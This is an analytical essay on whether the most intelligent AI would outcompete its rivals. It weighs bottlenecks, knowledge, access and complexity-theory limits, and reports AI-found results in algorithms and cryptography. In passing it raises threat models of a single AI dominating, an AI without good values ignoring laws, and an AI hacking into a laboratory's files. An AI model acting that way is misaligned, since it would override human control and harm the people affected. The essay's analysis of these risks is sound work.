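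Thorstad also doubts that more hardware brings proportionally more intelligence. Transistor counts in the best circuits rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. This is a good objection to measuring intelligence by transistor count, but a weaker one to the calculation above, because extra hardware can run more AI researchers without making any of them smarter.

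Thorstad argues against the claim that AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He accepts that falling productivity may not greatly hinder research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. He also argues, as Bostrom does, that slower growth would make it harder for one system to dominate. But growth can endanger rivals even without accelerating. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the example of AI that makes research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, so each year brings a decade of progress. A three-month lead would then be worth 30 months of progress at the old pace.

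### Bottlenecks and the limits of prediction

Bottlenecks are a better reason to expect small differences between advanced rivals. Thorstad points out that if a tenth of a process cannot speed up, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. Research on AI hardware also depends on mines, factories and power stations, which nobody can quickly make thousands of times more efficient.

Suppose a human team spends 90% of a project's time thinking and 10% on experiments that can't be sped up. If one AI thinks ten times as fast as the team and its rival 20 times as fast, the rival finishes 24% sooner. If they think 100 and 200 times as fast, the rival finishes only 4% sooner. A quality advantage could matter much more than speed here, because a better researcher might need fewer experiments.

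Benthall finds comparable limits in prediction, which he considers part of intelligence in any domain. He models a predictor that starts with beliefs and updates them on data by the rules of probability. By modifying itself, it can make its calculations more accurate until they are exact, and faster until they reach the limit of its hardware. It can't improve its starting beliefs by thought alone, because any good reason to change them would have to come from data. These limits might be far above human performance, and Benthall doesn't estimate how far. But a predictor that reached them could improve only by getting faster hardware or better data, and how easily it could get these would depend on its surroundings as well as its intelligence.

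## The case that knowledge, access and resources matter more

An AI's access to better data or hardware depends partly on who already controls them. Several writers therefore treat intelligence as an input whose value depends on other inputs. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, explains this with an idea from economics in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). An air force needs both planes and pilots, so once it runs out of planes, hiring more pilots does little good. Amodei proposes likewise asking how much being smarter would help with a task, and how soon. He calls the answer the "marginal returns to intelligence".

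Amodei imagines an AI that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and runs as millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He doesn't expect even this AI to transform the world in days, but he finds it just as implausible that it would add very little. He lists five things that could hold it back. The last column below applies his list to two competing AIs.

| Limit | Amodei's example | Could it hold back one rival more than the other? |
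|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals develop at a fixed pace, so experiments on them take time | Yes, if one has more laboratories or started earlier |
| Need for data | Particle physicists have many theories and too little data to choose between them | Yes, if one owns the data or the accelerator |
| Intrinsic complexity | Even a very powerful AI could predict the motion of three bodies under gravity only slightly further ahead | Only a little, through better measurements |
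| Constraints from humans | The law requires clinical trials | Yes, if one has permission or ignores the rules |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | No |

Even if the returns to intelligence are low, the gains may be unevenly spread, because most of them could go to whoever has the data, laboratories or legal permission that rivals lack. The human constraints also restrain only those who respect them. Amodei says that an AI with good values would not want to break laws or harm people, and that an AI without such values is a different and more dangerous case. His later essay on AI's risks, *The Adolescence of Technology*, starts from the same definition of powerful AI, so he evidently doesn't think that these limits make it safe.

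Amodei also expects greater intelligence to overcome many of the limits over time. Researchers might learn from cells in a dish what they now learn from live animals, or build the bigger accelerator. He thinks more than half of all progress in biology comes from major discoveries such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, which happen about once a year, and that more talented researchers could make them at least ten times as often. His evidence is that the same few people often make these discoveries, and that many could have come years earlier. CRISPR took 25 years to get from a curiosity in bacteria to a tool. This evidence is suggestive, but it doesn't separate talent from access. Early success brings a scientist money, staff and equipment, which make a second success more likely, and biologists spent part of those 25 years finding out what the bacterial sequences were for.

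### Knowledge that has to come first

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022) that Newton achieved more than Archimedes because he lived later and had more to build on, not because he was smarter. Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at Pfizer, also uses Archimedes as an example in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026). Luuk supposes that the theory of relativity is 1,000 steps from prehistoric knowledge, and places Archimedes at about step 150, Leibniz at 600 and Einstein at 950. Nobody could get from 150 to 950 in one lifetime, because the later steps need algebraic notation, planetary observations and experimental results that did not yet exist.

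The numbers are made up, but the point is hard to dispute. It is less useful for comparing rivals who live at the same time. Newton and Leibniz worked out calculus independently, which suggests the knowledge of their day had made it possible. But thousands of educated people could read much the same books and did not invent calculus. Knowledge explains the difference between contemporaries only if some have knowledge that the others can't get. For AI developers, that could mean unpublished research, private data or a record of which experiments failed.

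### Power that comes from other people

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, want to ask about power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, instead of intelligence. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet. People have always gained power by using tools, and Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people using AI. They expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, because companies must first turn new methods into products and people must then change how they work. They also expect people and organisations to remain in control during that time.

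*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, by Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, still maintained much of this view in November 2026, saying that human and organisational change would limit the pace of transformation more than AI's capabilities would. But in a keynote that July, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said that the framework holds unless something like recursive self-improvement makes the future unlike the past. Most people who expect one AI to dominate expect such a break, so the history of electricity can't settle the dispute with them.

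The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026) that power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to make many people cooperate. If intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals in many domains, he writes, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. If it is skill with abstract ideas, the most intelligent people, such as physicists, are not the most powerful. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, though Britain grew powerful partly because it had many people like him. Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else by ordinary commercial means, rather than a single AI to outthink the world.

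A reader replied to Patel that thousands of near-identical AIs could combine a physicist's understanding with a politician's social skill and pursue shared goals without first winning each other's trust. This would set them apart from human groups, although they would still need people's permission for many things, at least at first. Patel's argument is also mainly about how an advantage in AI turns into power. If one automated firm outcompeted all the others, it would still have taken most of the gains.

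Barak and Edelman apply a similar argument to planning. They imagine a company with a human chief executive and AI engineers competing against one that AI runs entirely. They expect the all-AI company to have little or no advantage, because AI will be most useful for work that someone can judge on its own merits, such as a bridge design or software. Nobody can judge a ten-year strategy until the ten years are over, and too many unpredictable things happen in that time for a more elaborate plan to help much.

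Barak and Edelman cite the scores of Swedish men on army entrance tests. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees about 0.85, and members of parliament about 0.7. Yet those executives earned 1.93 million kronor a year, three times as much as the doctors. They argue that if leadership depended mainly on processing information, leaders would come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above average.

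The same figures also support the opposite conclusion. Executives of companies with 10 to 24 employees scored about 0.4 standard deviations above average and were paid 675,000 kronor. Those at companies with 25 to 249 employees scored about 0.6 above average and were paid 1.05 million, and those at larger companies scored about 0.85 above average and were paid 1.93 million. Within this one occupation, a difference of less than half a standard deviation in test scores goes with almost three times the pay. Like other correlations between test scores and success, neither comparison isolates the effect of intelligence.

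One reader objected that an AI needs only one successful long-range plan, so Barak and Edelman would have to show that no such plan exists. Another doubted that scientists have short horizons and leaders long ones. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture long before Grigori Perelman completed the proof, while many companies plan no further ahead than the next quarter.

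### Luuk's limit on the speedup

Luuk tries to say how much intelligence, knowledge and control each contribute. He scores an agent from 0 to 1 on intelligence (I), relevant knowledge (K) and control (C), which means the actions that it can carry out, and adds up three routes to having an effect on the world:

competence = IKC + KC + C = C(1 + K + IK)

Doubling control doubles competence, but if knowledge and control stay fixed, raising intelligence from zero to the maximum increases competence by at most half, from 2C to 3C when K is 1. These results follow from how Luuk set up the formula, which he offers as an accounting device, not a measured law. He also counts an AI hacking into a laboratory's files as a gain in control, although other writers would count it as a benefit of intelligence.

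He then asks how much faster a more intelligent agent can make discoveries. Suppose that an agent has a pool of hypotheses to test and a share r of them are productive. With probability b, which stands for its intelligence, the agent picks the best productive hypothesis. Otherwise it picks at random and succeeds with probability r. Its chance of a productive pick is therefore

p(b) = b + (1 − b)r

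If each test takes the same time, an agent with b1 is p(b1)/p(b2) times as fast as a rival with a lower b2. For b1 = 0.9, b2 = 0.1 and r = 0.01, the chances p(b1) and p(b2) are 0.901 and 0.109, so the smarter agent is about 8.3 times as fast.

This ratio can never exceed b1/b2, which is 9 here. The reason is that p(b)/b equals 1 − r + r/b, which gets smaller as b gets larger. So p(b1)/b1 is no larger than p(b2)/b2, and rearranging gives p(b1)/p(b2) ≤ b1/b2. Random luck helps both agents but makes a bigger difference to the weaker one. The speedup is 1.7 if half of the hypotheses are productive and 4.8 if one in ten are, and it approaches 9 as productive hypotheses become very rare. Measured by b, the returns are at most proportional, because an agent with a 10% higher b is at most 10% faster.

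Luuk also ran simulations in which agents searched among 100 real hypotheses and up to 900 duds. The value of accepting one hypothesis depended on which others the agent had accepted, and the agent could test some only after confirming others. A test took 1 unit of time in the digital scenarios and 100 in the physical ones. In two scenarios, compulsory approvals made the tests of ten important hypotheses take 20 times as long in the digital domain and 5 times as long in the physical one. The agents began with 70% of the knowledge in the first two scenarios and 10% in the others. The table gives the average time, over 100 runs, that an agent took to make all the gains it could find.

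| Scenario | Duds per real hypothesis | b = 0.1 | b = 0.9 | b = 1 (perfect chooser) | Speedup of 0.9 over 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High knowledge, no duds | 0 | 22.0 | 12.2 | 11.4 | 1.8 |
| High knowledge, some duds | 3 | 97.8 | 13.1 | 11.7 | 7.5 |
| Digital | 9 | 90.3 | 10.5 | 9.4 | 8.6 |
| Digital with approvals | 9 | 146 | 51.5 | 50.3 | 2.8 |
| Physical | 9 | 8,753 | 979 | 902 | 8.9 |
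| Physical with approvals | 9 | 10,093 | 1,846 | 1,732 | 5.5 |

In Luuk's simulation, even a perfect chooser needed 902 units of time in the physical domain and 9.4 in the digital one. It ran about nine tests in each, but Luuk had assumed that a physical test takes 100 times as long. The result therefore follows from his assumption that no amount of intelligence can shorten a test. He admits that better instruments could make later tests much faster, but his simulation leaves this out.

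In the digital domain, requiring approvals made the agent with b = 0.1 take 1.6 times as long and the agent with b = 0.9 take 4.9 times as long. The smarter agent slowed down more because it had spent so little time on anything else. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which is also behind Thorstad's point about bottlenecks. Luuk concludes that governments and companies should focus on restricting what AI systems can do and know, for example by requiring several people to approve a dangerous action. His argument is weakest in purely digital settings, where tests are fast and an AI may not need anyone's approval.

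The ceiling on the speedup still allows very large advantages over weak rivals. Because b is a probability, it can't exceed 1, so by definition no agent can be more than ten times as fast as a rival with b = 0.1. But Luuk's weakest agent has a b of 0.0009, which puts the ceiling for an agent with 0.9 at 1,000, and the speedup in the physical simulation was 82. We can't yet apply the formula to real science because nobody has measured b for human researchers or AI systems. The simulated agents also all ended up with roughly equal results, so the smarter ones had only a speed advantage, whereas a smarter agent in the real world might think of hypotheses that aren't in its rival's pool.

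Luuk notes that his model leaves out competitive races, where even a modest speedup can decide the outcome. If one unit of time is an hour, the smarter agent finishes in 41 days in the physical scenario without approvals, while its rival takes a year. In the digital scenario, the smarter agent finishes a little over three days ahead. Slow experiments barely change the speedup, but they make the head start about a hundred times as long. They would give the world more warning before a superintelligent AI finished a dangerous project, but also give the AI's owner almost eleven months in which nobody else had the result.

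A rival with more resources could still catch up. If one hypothesis in a hundred is productive, an agent with b = 0.1 and about eight times as many laboratories could match a smarter agent's rate of discovery by running tests in parallel, much as a weaker chess player can win with extra pieces. Luuk warns that this only partly works, because many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.

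### Predicting and controlling

Amodei's three-body example and Barak and Edelman's scepticism about long-range plans both rely on chaos, the tendency of small errors to grow exponentially in some systems. If the error in a weather forecast doubled every two days, measuring today's weather ten times as accurately would extend the useful forecast by only 6.6 days. Each further tenfold improvement would add the same 6.6 days, so measuring it a thousand times as accurately would extend the forecast by 20.

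Barak and Edelman conclude that sophisticated methods outperform a rule of thumb only within a certain range. They cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who advises forecasters not to waste effort on questions that are too easy or impenetrable. *The Power of Intelligence*, an essay on how far a superintelligence could outdo us, adds that any limit on a mind with unlimited computing power and memory also applies to every lesser mind. The best AI would therefore have no advantage over the second best on questions beyond that limit.

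But an agent can often control what it can't predict. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees by measuring the temperature and correcting it, without a weather forecast. If errors double every two days and a controller makes a correction every day, an error grows by only 41% before the next correction, so the controller never needs a forecast of more than a day. An AI that runs a company might likewise revise a short plan every hour instead of relying on a ten-year one. Chaos would then limit it much less than Barak and Edelman suggest.

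Controlling something, however, requires access to it. The thermostat works because someone has connected it to a heater, and nobody has anything comparable for the atmosphere. An AI would need up-to-date information and permission to act, which are the kinds of access that Luuk and Patel emphasise. Control also does not always favour the smarter agent. A cleverer thermostat would keep the room hardly any closer to 20 degrees than a very simple one does. Intelligence would be a larger advantage against an opponent trying to push the temperature somewhere else.

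### What forecasting contests show

In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly compares bots with professional forecasters, and Ben Wilson published the latest results in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026). A team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. This is a statistical tie, since if the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least as large about 94% of the time. The bots had trailed by 11.3 points in the third quarter of 2024, by 20 in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

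A tie could mean that both teams had reached the limit of what anyone can predict about such questions, or that the bots were still improving and happened to be passing the professionals that summer. The gap narrowed by a further point between spring and summer, but that change is too small to distinguish from chance, so the scores fit both explanations. We would have much better evidence of a limit if the scores did not improve for several more seasons while the underlying models did. Four of the ten professionals also scored higher than every individual bot. That may have been luck, but if it was skill, the bots still have room to improve.

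The results show that AI's advantage differs greatly between fields. As Robert de Neufville notes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), language models could by then solve important open problems in mathematics, yet at forecasting the best bots had only drawn level with ten people. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, so using more bots didn't make up for lower quality. But the questions covered only a few months, so we can learn little from the comparison about strategies that take ten years. It also measures only how accurate the forecasts were, not how much that accuracy would earn.

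Other evidence from 2026 makes a ceiling at the human level less likely. On 20 August a bot was leading the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, with 661 points to the best human's 621. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander reports that one start-up founder's AI had turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months, and that another founder's was beating the stock market by 25%. A forecaster can make money on such markets only by being more accurate than the prices other traders have set. If such profits last, the crowd has been missing things that could be predicted. The profits also show how much a forecaster can earn from a small advantage in accuracy if it can place many bets and reinvest the winnings.

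Narayanan and Kapoor made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. Barak and Edelman were also sceptical about manipulation, noting that being far more intelligent than a dog is little help in persuading it to give up a bone. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI now beats expert human persuaders in written conversation. That doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because people can change their minds without acting against their interests. The AI's advantage seems to come from writing quickly and fitting more information into a conversation, which is closer to a speed advantage than to deeper insight.

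The paper also considers who would benefit from the most persuasive systems. If only some people can use them, those people could gain power over everyone else. If both sides in a dispute have equal access, power could go instead to the companies that build and control the systems.

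## What complexity theorems say about comparing two problem solvers

Complexity theory includes strong results about what no solver can do, but very few of its theorems compare one solver with another, and those that do mostly compare kinds of machine. Some people nonetheless think it implies that the best AI could do little more than the second best. If that were true, equal access to the best AI would hardly matter.

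### What a hardness theorem asserts

A hardness theorem gives a lower bound on the number of steps, or other resource, that a kind of algorithm needs to solve a problem. Usually, the theorem is that for every algorithm of this kind that always answers correctly, there are infinitely many sizes n for which some input of size n takes at least f(n) steps. For an NP-hard problem, f(n) can be any fixed power of n if P and NP differ.

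We can't use the theorem to rank algorithms, because it covers all of them. One solver may take 2^n steps and another 1.3^n. Both take exponential time, so a proof that the problem requires exponential time would apply to both, even though the second solver is more than two billion times as fast at n = 50.

Two algorithms with the same worst-case guarantee can also be slow on different inputs. If a computer divides its time equally between them and stops when either finishes, it takes at most twice as long as it would have taken running only the one that is faster on that input.

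The theorem also doesn't apply to any particular input size. A program could store the answers to every input up to size 1,000 and search exhaustively above that, and its growth rate would be the same as that of a program that always searches. Such a table would usually be too big to build, but even a partial one helps, as stored openings do in chess programs. The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* makes the related point that even if no algorithm solves every instance of a problem quickly, a person or an AI may solve a particular instance by spotting a regularity in it, or may find that they don't need to solve it.

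### A million times faster, or a better method

Suppose the largest problem a solver can finish in the time it has is size 50, and the solver then becomes a million times faster. How much larger a problem it can now finish depends on how quickly running time grows with problem size.

| Steps needed for size n | Largest size before | Largest size when a million times faster |
|---|---|---|
| n | 50 | 50 million |
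| n^2 | 50 | 50,000 |
| n^3 | 50 | 5,000 |
| 2^n | 50 | about 70 |
| 1.3^n, with the same budget as 2^n | about 132 | about 185 |

If solving a problem of size n takes n^2 steps, a solver that can run a million times as many steps can handle problems 1,000 times as large, since 1,000 squared is a million. If it takes 2^n steps, the same speedup adds only about 20 to the size, whatever size the solver could handle before, because a million is about 2^20.

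If the machine stays as it was but the method takes 1.3^n steps instead of 2^n, the same budget of 2^50 steps is enough for n up to 50 × ln 2 / ln 1.3, or about 132. The old method would need a machine about 5 trillion trillion times as fast to get that far.

On problems smaller than about size 32, the old method on the million-times-faster machine still finishes before the new method on the original one. Each step of the new method might also take longer, but at size 50 its steps would have to be more than two billion times as slow for it to lose to the old method on the same machine. A faster machine and a better method reinforce each other. A million-fold speedup increases the largest size that can be handled by about 53 for the new method, but by only 20 for the old one.

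The example is close to a real problem called 3-SAT. The task is to decide whether any combination of true and false values for n variables meets a list of conditions, each of the form "x or y or not z". Checking every combination takes about 2^n steps, and by 2019 researchers had a method that took roughly 1.31^n. In October 2026 a Claude model found a method whose exponent grows more slowly than n, so for large enough n it takes fewer steps than 1.3^n, 1.01^n or any other exponential. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model found the core of the algorithm with no human input. The algorithm refutes the exponential-time hypothesis, as does a similar one that a model at OpenAI found independently.

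At any practical size, though, OpenAI's algorithm gives no advantage. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses (the individual conditions), a number with more than 39,000 digits. On any input that would fit in a computer, the algorithm is therefore slower than the 2019 method, despite its far better growth rate. Depending on the size of the input, a better method can help more than any conceivable increase in speed or not help at all.

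### Ways around the worst case

Typical inputs can be much easier than the worst ones. Planning software often turns a schedule into a satisfiability problem, a list of conditions on true-or-false variables like those in 3-SAT. *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes 2012 results from the computer scientist Jussi Rintanen, whose planner solved a satellite-scheduling problem with almost 20 million variables and 70 million clauses in 14.5 seconds, without having to undo a choice. Random formulas can be much harder. Exact programs have long struggled with random 3-SAT formulas of around a thousand variables when there are about 4.3 clauses per variable, the borderline between usually having a solution and usually having none. The satellite problem was a standard benchmark from the planning competitions and had regularities that a program could exploit, while a random formula has almost none.

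Theorists can explain some of these successes. The simplex method takes exponential time on specially constructed inputs, but Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng proved in 2001 that its expected time becomes polynomial when the data contain slight random errors. The bad inputs are so isolated that they rarely occur by chance.

An opponent who chooses the inputs could still find the hard ones. Quicksort, a popular sorting method, needs about 25 million comparisons on average to sort a million items, but simple versions need 500 billion on the worst arrangement. If the program chooses at random which items to compare the others with, no arrangement is reliably bad, because the opponent can't predict the choices.

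Randomness also helps when a tiny risk of error is acceptable. Each round of a standard test for prime numbers has at least a three-in-four chance of detecting a number that isn't prime. After 20 independent rounds, the chance of missing it is less than one in a trillion. But most theorists doubt that randomness makes any hard problem easy. They expect that if a randomised algorithm can solve a problem in polynomial time, some algorithm without random choices can too. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the corresponding statement for algorithms with very little memory, one of the results Aaronson lists on his blog, *Shtetl-Optimized*.

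A solver can save far more time by accepting an answer that is nearly the best. By 2007, as Branwen notes, researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible. If P and NP differ, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a tour within 0.8% of the shortest for every set of distances, even when going directly between two places is never longer than going through a third. The world tour came much closer because real places on a globe aren't the worst case.

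Good approximations also leave little for a better solver to gain. A perfect solver could shorten the world tour by less than 0.05%, so a company using it would travel almost as far as a rival using the 2007 tour. The better solver might still find its tour much sooner, which would matter if the list of places kept changing.

Special structure in a problem can remove the difficulty altogether. Sorting n items by comparing pairs takes roughly n log n comparisons. But if the items are people's ages in whole years, a program can count how many people are 0, 1, 2 and so on, in a single pass through the list. Protein folding, one of Naam's examples of an exponentially difficult problem, is NP-hard in standard simplified models, yet DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of most natural proteins well. A protein that folded too slowly would be of little use to a cell, so evolution has probably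 left mostly the easier cases.

Sometimes the best approach is to change the problem. A warehouse robot may not see as well as a person, but Branwen points out that the owner can put barcodes on the floor so that the robot always knows where it is. Only someone who controls the warehouse can do this, so here the advantage comes from access as well as intelligence.

Being smarter therefore helps little when everyone already has a nearly perfect approximation, or when the input has no pattern to find. A smarter solver gains most on problems with structure its rivals have overlooked.

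### Limits that are harder to get around

For some problems, even a good approximation is hard to guarantee. In Max-3SAT, the goal is to satisfy as many clauses as possible. Each clause has three different variables, and only one of the eight ways to set them violates it. Setting each variable by a coin flip therefore satisfies 87.5% of the clauses on average. Johan Håstad proved in 1997 that if P and NP differ, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any fixed share above 87.5%, even on formulas where some setting satisfies every clause. By this measure, the best efficient algorithm is no better than coin flips. But good programs do much better than 87.5% on ordinary inputs, so a smarter solver can still have an advantage.

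Max Cut has a similar limit. The task is to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A method from the 1990s guarantees at least 87.8% of the maximum. Until October 2026, the argument that no efficient algorithm could guarantee more depended on an extra assumption, the Unique Games Conjecture. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that OpenAI has released an AI-generated proof of the conjecture, so the limit now requires only that P and NP differ.

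Other limits come from the amount of information a solver has to collect, and have nothing to do with P and NP. A combination lock with 10,000 settings and no clues takes about 5,000 attempts on average, however intelligent the solver is. Speed helps proportionally, so someone who tries settings twice as fast opens the lock in half the time.

If the solver can choose its own yes-or-no questions, method matters a great deal. It can find one item in a million with 20 questions if each one halves the possibilities, but it needs about 500,000 on average if it guesses the items one at a time. Once two rivals both know how to halve the possibilities, though, neither can improve further, because 19 questions can distinguish only 524,288 items.

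A quantum computer can find the right box among a million unmarked boxes with about 785 queries, and theorists have proved that no quantum method can do much better. *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (Aaronson, 2026) explains that, on most inputs to yes-or-no problems, no quantum algorithm can have more than a polynomial advantage in queries over ordinary algorithms. This is a rare example of a theorem that compares two kinds of solver on typical inputs. A polynomial advantage can still be large, since an ordinary search for the right box takes about 500,000 queries instead of 785.

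The amount of data can be a limit too. Telling a fair coin from one that lands heads 51% of the time, with a 5% risk of error either way, takes about 27,000 flips, and about four times as many if the bias is half as large. No analysis of the results is better than counting the heads, so a superintelligence that saw only the flips would do no better than a person who counted them correctly, though it might not need the flips if it could examine the coin.

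The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in the 1990s, describe a world in which every problem is like the combination lock. If all possible problems of a given size are equally likely, every search method that never tries an option twice has the same average performance, including random guessing. But nearly all of these problems have no pattern. For example, there are 2^100 ways to label 100 items "yes" or "no", and programs shorter than 80 bits could generate fewer than one in a million of them. If real problems were like this, people would also do no better than chance. The theorems do establish that no solver can be best at everything, but a good solver may do badly only on problems that nobody ever needs to solve.

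Cryptography needs problems that are hard on nearly every input, since a code would be useless if most of its keys were easy to find. A proof that P and NP differ would not by itself show that such problems exist, because it would show only that some problems in NP are hard in the worst case. Cryptographers therefore rely on stronger assumptions about particular problems.

| Limit | What it rules out | What it depends on |
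|---|---|---|
| Searching without clues | Finding the answer in much less than half of the attempts, on average | Nothing further: proved |
| Sorting by comparisons | Using much less than n log n comparisons | Nothing further: proved |
| Telling two similar coins apart | A reliable answer from too few flips | Nothing further: proved |
| Max-3SAT | An efficient guarantee above 87.5% | P differing from NP |
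| Max Cut | An efficient guarantee above 87.8% | P differing from NP |
| Edit distance | Taking much less than n^2 steps | A hypothesis that is now known to be false |
| Cryptography | Finding most keys efficiently | Unproved assumptions about particular problems |

Edit distance is the smallest number of single-letter changes needed to turn one string of letters into another, which biologists use to compare genes. In 2015 Arturs Backurs and Piotr Indyk proved that any method of computing it in much less than n^2 time, for strings of length n, would refute a strong form of the exponential-time hypothesis. That strong form is false, so their theorem no longer gives a reason to think such a method is impossible. As Szeider notes, the same is true of every lower bound that assumes the hypothesis. Somebody might now find a faster method and gain an advantage that experts had thought unattainable.

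### How much room is left for a better solver

A lower bound alone doesn't tell us which of two solvers is better, but if we also know a good algorithm, we can calculate the most that anyone could improve on it. Sorting a million items by comparing pairs takes at least 18.49 million comparisons in the worst case, because the method has to distinguish between all possible orders. Merge sort, which John von Neumann devised in 1945, never needs more than about 18.95 million. A superintelligence limited to comparisons could therefore reduce merge sort's worst case by at most 2.5%.

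The minimum-spanning-tree problem was also close to its limit before AI was applied to it. The problem is to connect all the points of a network at the lowest total cost, such as linking towns to a power grid. An algorithm has to read the whole network, so none can be faster than linear. Aaronson (2026) writes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that theorists already had a randomised algorithm that took linear time. The best one without random choices took n·α(n) steps, where α is the inverse of the Ackermann function. α grows so slowly that it is at most 4 for any network that could physically exist.

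On 23 November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a linear-time algorithm that makes no random choices. They wrote that the AI model GPT-6.2 Astra had generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention", and that they had then checked and simplified them. The problem had been open for decades, and the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had spent about two years on it. But for someone planning a power grid, removing α could cut the number of steps by a factor of four at most, and the new algorithm could even be slower if each step takes longer. The AI had solved a problem that defeated many experts, but earlier algorithms were already so fast that there was almost no room for a practical advantage.

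Matrix multiplication, which takes up most of the computing in neural networks, had more room for improvement. The method that students learn takes about n^3 steps to multiply two n-by-n grids of numbers, and theorists had reduced the exponent to about 2.373. OpenAI reduced it to 9/4 in October 2026. The next month it proved that no method can go lower, a result Aaronson (2026) describes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*. Ignoring constant factors, exponents of 3, 2.373 and 9/4 give a trillion, 3.1 billion and 1 billion steps for grids with 10,000 rows. No future AI can find a method with a smaller exponent, but rivals can still compete on constant factors, which often determine whether a method is useful in practice.

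A lower bound can also be far below what the best known method needs. On the day the spanning-tree paper appeared, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of a conjecture about the permanent, a number computed from an n-by-n grid of numbers. Anthropic's version implies that computing it by addition and multiplication takes at least exp(c·(ln n)^(4/3)) operations for some constant c, which eventually exceeds every polynomial. If c were 1, the bound at n = 100 would be about 2,100 operations, fewer than the 10,000 numbers in the grid. The best known method takes about 2^100, roughly a million trillion trillion. The true minimum could be almost anywhere between the two, so someone who found a better method could gain a small advantage or an enormous one.

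### People, machines and the value of a label

A proof that P and NP differ would not settle whether AI can outdo people. In a passage quoted in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Aaronson writes that the P versus NP question "says nothing about the differences, or lack thereof, between humans and machines". If P and NP differ, the same limit probably applies to brains and computers. Robots could defeat humanity without solving every NP problem quickly, because they would only need better rules of thumb than ours. In late November 2026, Aaronson was 96% confident that P and NP differ, and the next day he wrote that a proof felt "not far". Such a proof would remove any doubt about Håstad's limit, but it would not change how strong AI is relative to people.

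Knowing a problem's complexity class is still useful. In an online discussion with gwern (Branwen's username) about Branwen's essay, lazygraduatestudent, who studies complexity theory, accepts that typical inputs and constant factors matter, but argues that many problems are hard in practice and that there are theoretical reasons for this. One example is working out who would win a game of Go from a random position if both players played perfectly. Even a quantum computer the size of the galaxy might not manage this before the universe ended. An AI can beat human players easily without solving this problem, because people can't solve it either.

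Branwen replies that this leaves open the sceptics' claim that all solvers are about equally powerful, since none can solve the hard problems. The record of Go programs is a good answer to that claim. So if all we know about a task is that it is NP-hard, we have some reason to expect that no AI will do it perfectly on large instances, but much less reason to expect two AIs to do it equally well.

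Lazygraduatestudent also draws a more hopeful analogy from the theorem that any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, given enough time and memory. People might likewise be able to understand anything an AI could, though perhaps a million times more slowly. Branwen objects that a person may not have enough memory, and that a notepad can't replace another hundred billion neurons. Even if the analogy holds, a person working at a millionth of the AI's speed would be at a disadvantage in a contest, because they would take 114 years to follow what the AI had worked out in an hour.

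### When presumed hardness gives way

Cryptography was supposed to be the clearest case of a limit that intelligence couldn't overcome. In the essay on Pebblebed's website, Adams wrote that "serious people are (mostly) not worried" that powerful AI would make it obsolete. Lazygraduatestudent argued that, under plausible assumptions, people could use cryptography to keep messages secret from a superintelligence.

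On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in a joint statement that each company, working separately, had discovered flaws in certain cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. Both made the discovery while testing models they had not yet released. The flaws lie in the mathematics itself, so they were there long before anyone noticed them. The companies did not name the algorithms or publish their methods, and said there was no immediate threat to the public. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that on 3 December the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and relevant to algorithms in current use.

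This did not overturn any theorem, because nobody had proved the affected systems secure. People trusted them because many experts had looked for weaknesses and found none that mattered. That failure is evidence about the experts' ability as well as the problem's difficulty, so it becomes less reassuring when a more capable solver starts looking.

The returns to intelligence are also unusually uneven here. If guessing keys were the only way to break a code, its users could cancel out a million-fold increase in an attacker's speed by making the key 20 bits longer. They can't always counter a better method so easily. An attacker could become steadily more capable for years without gaining anything, then find a method that works and read messages no rival could.

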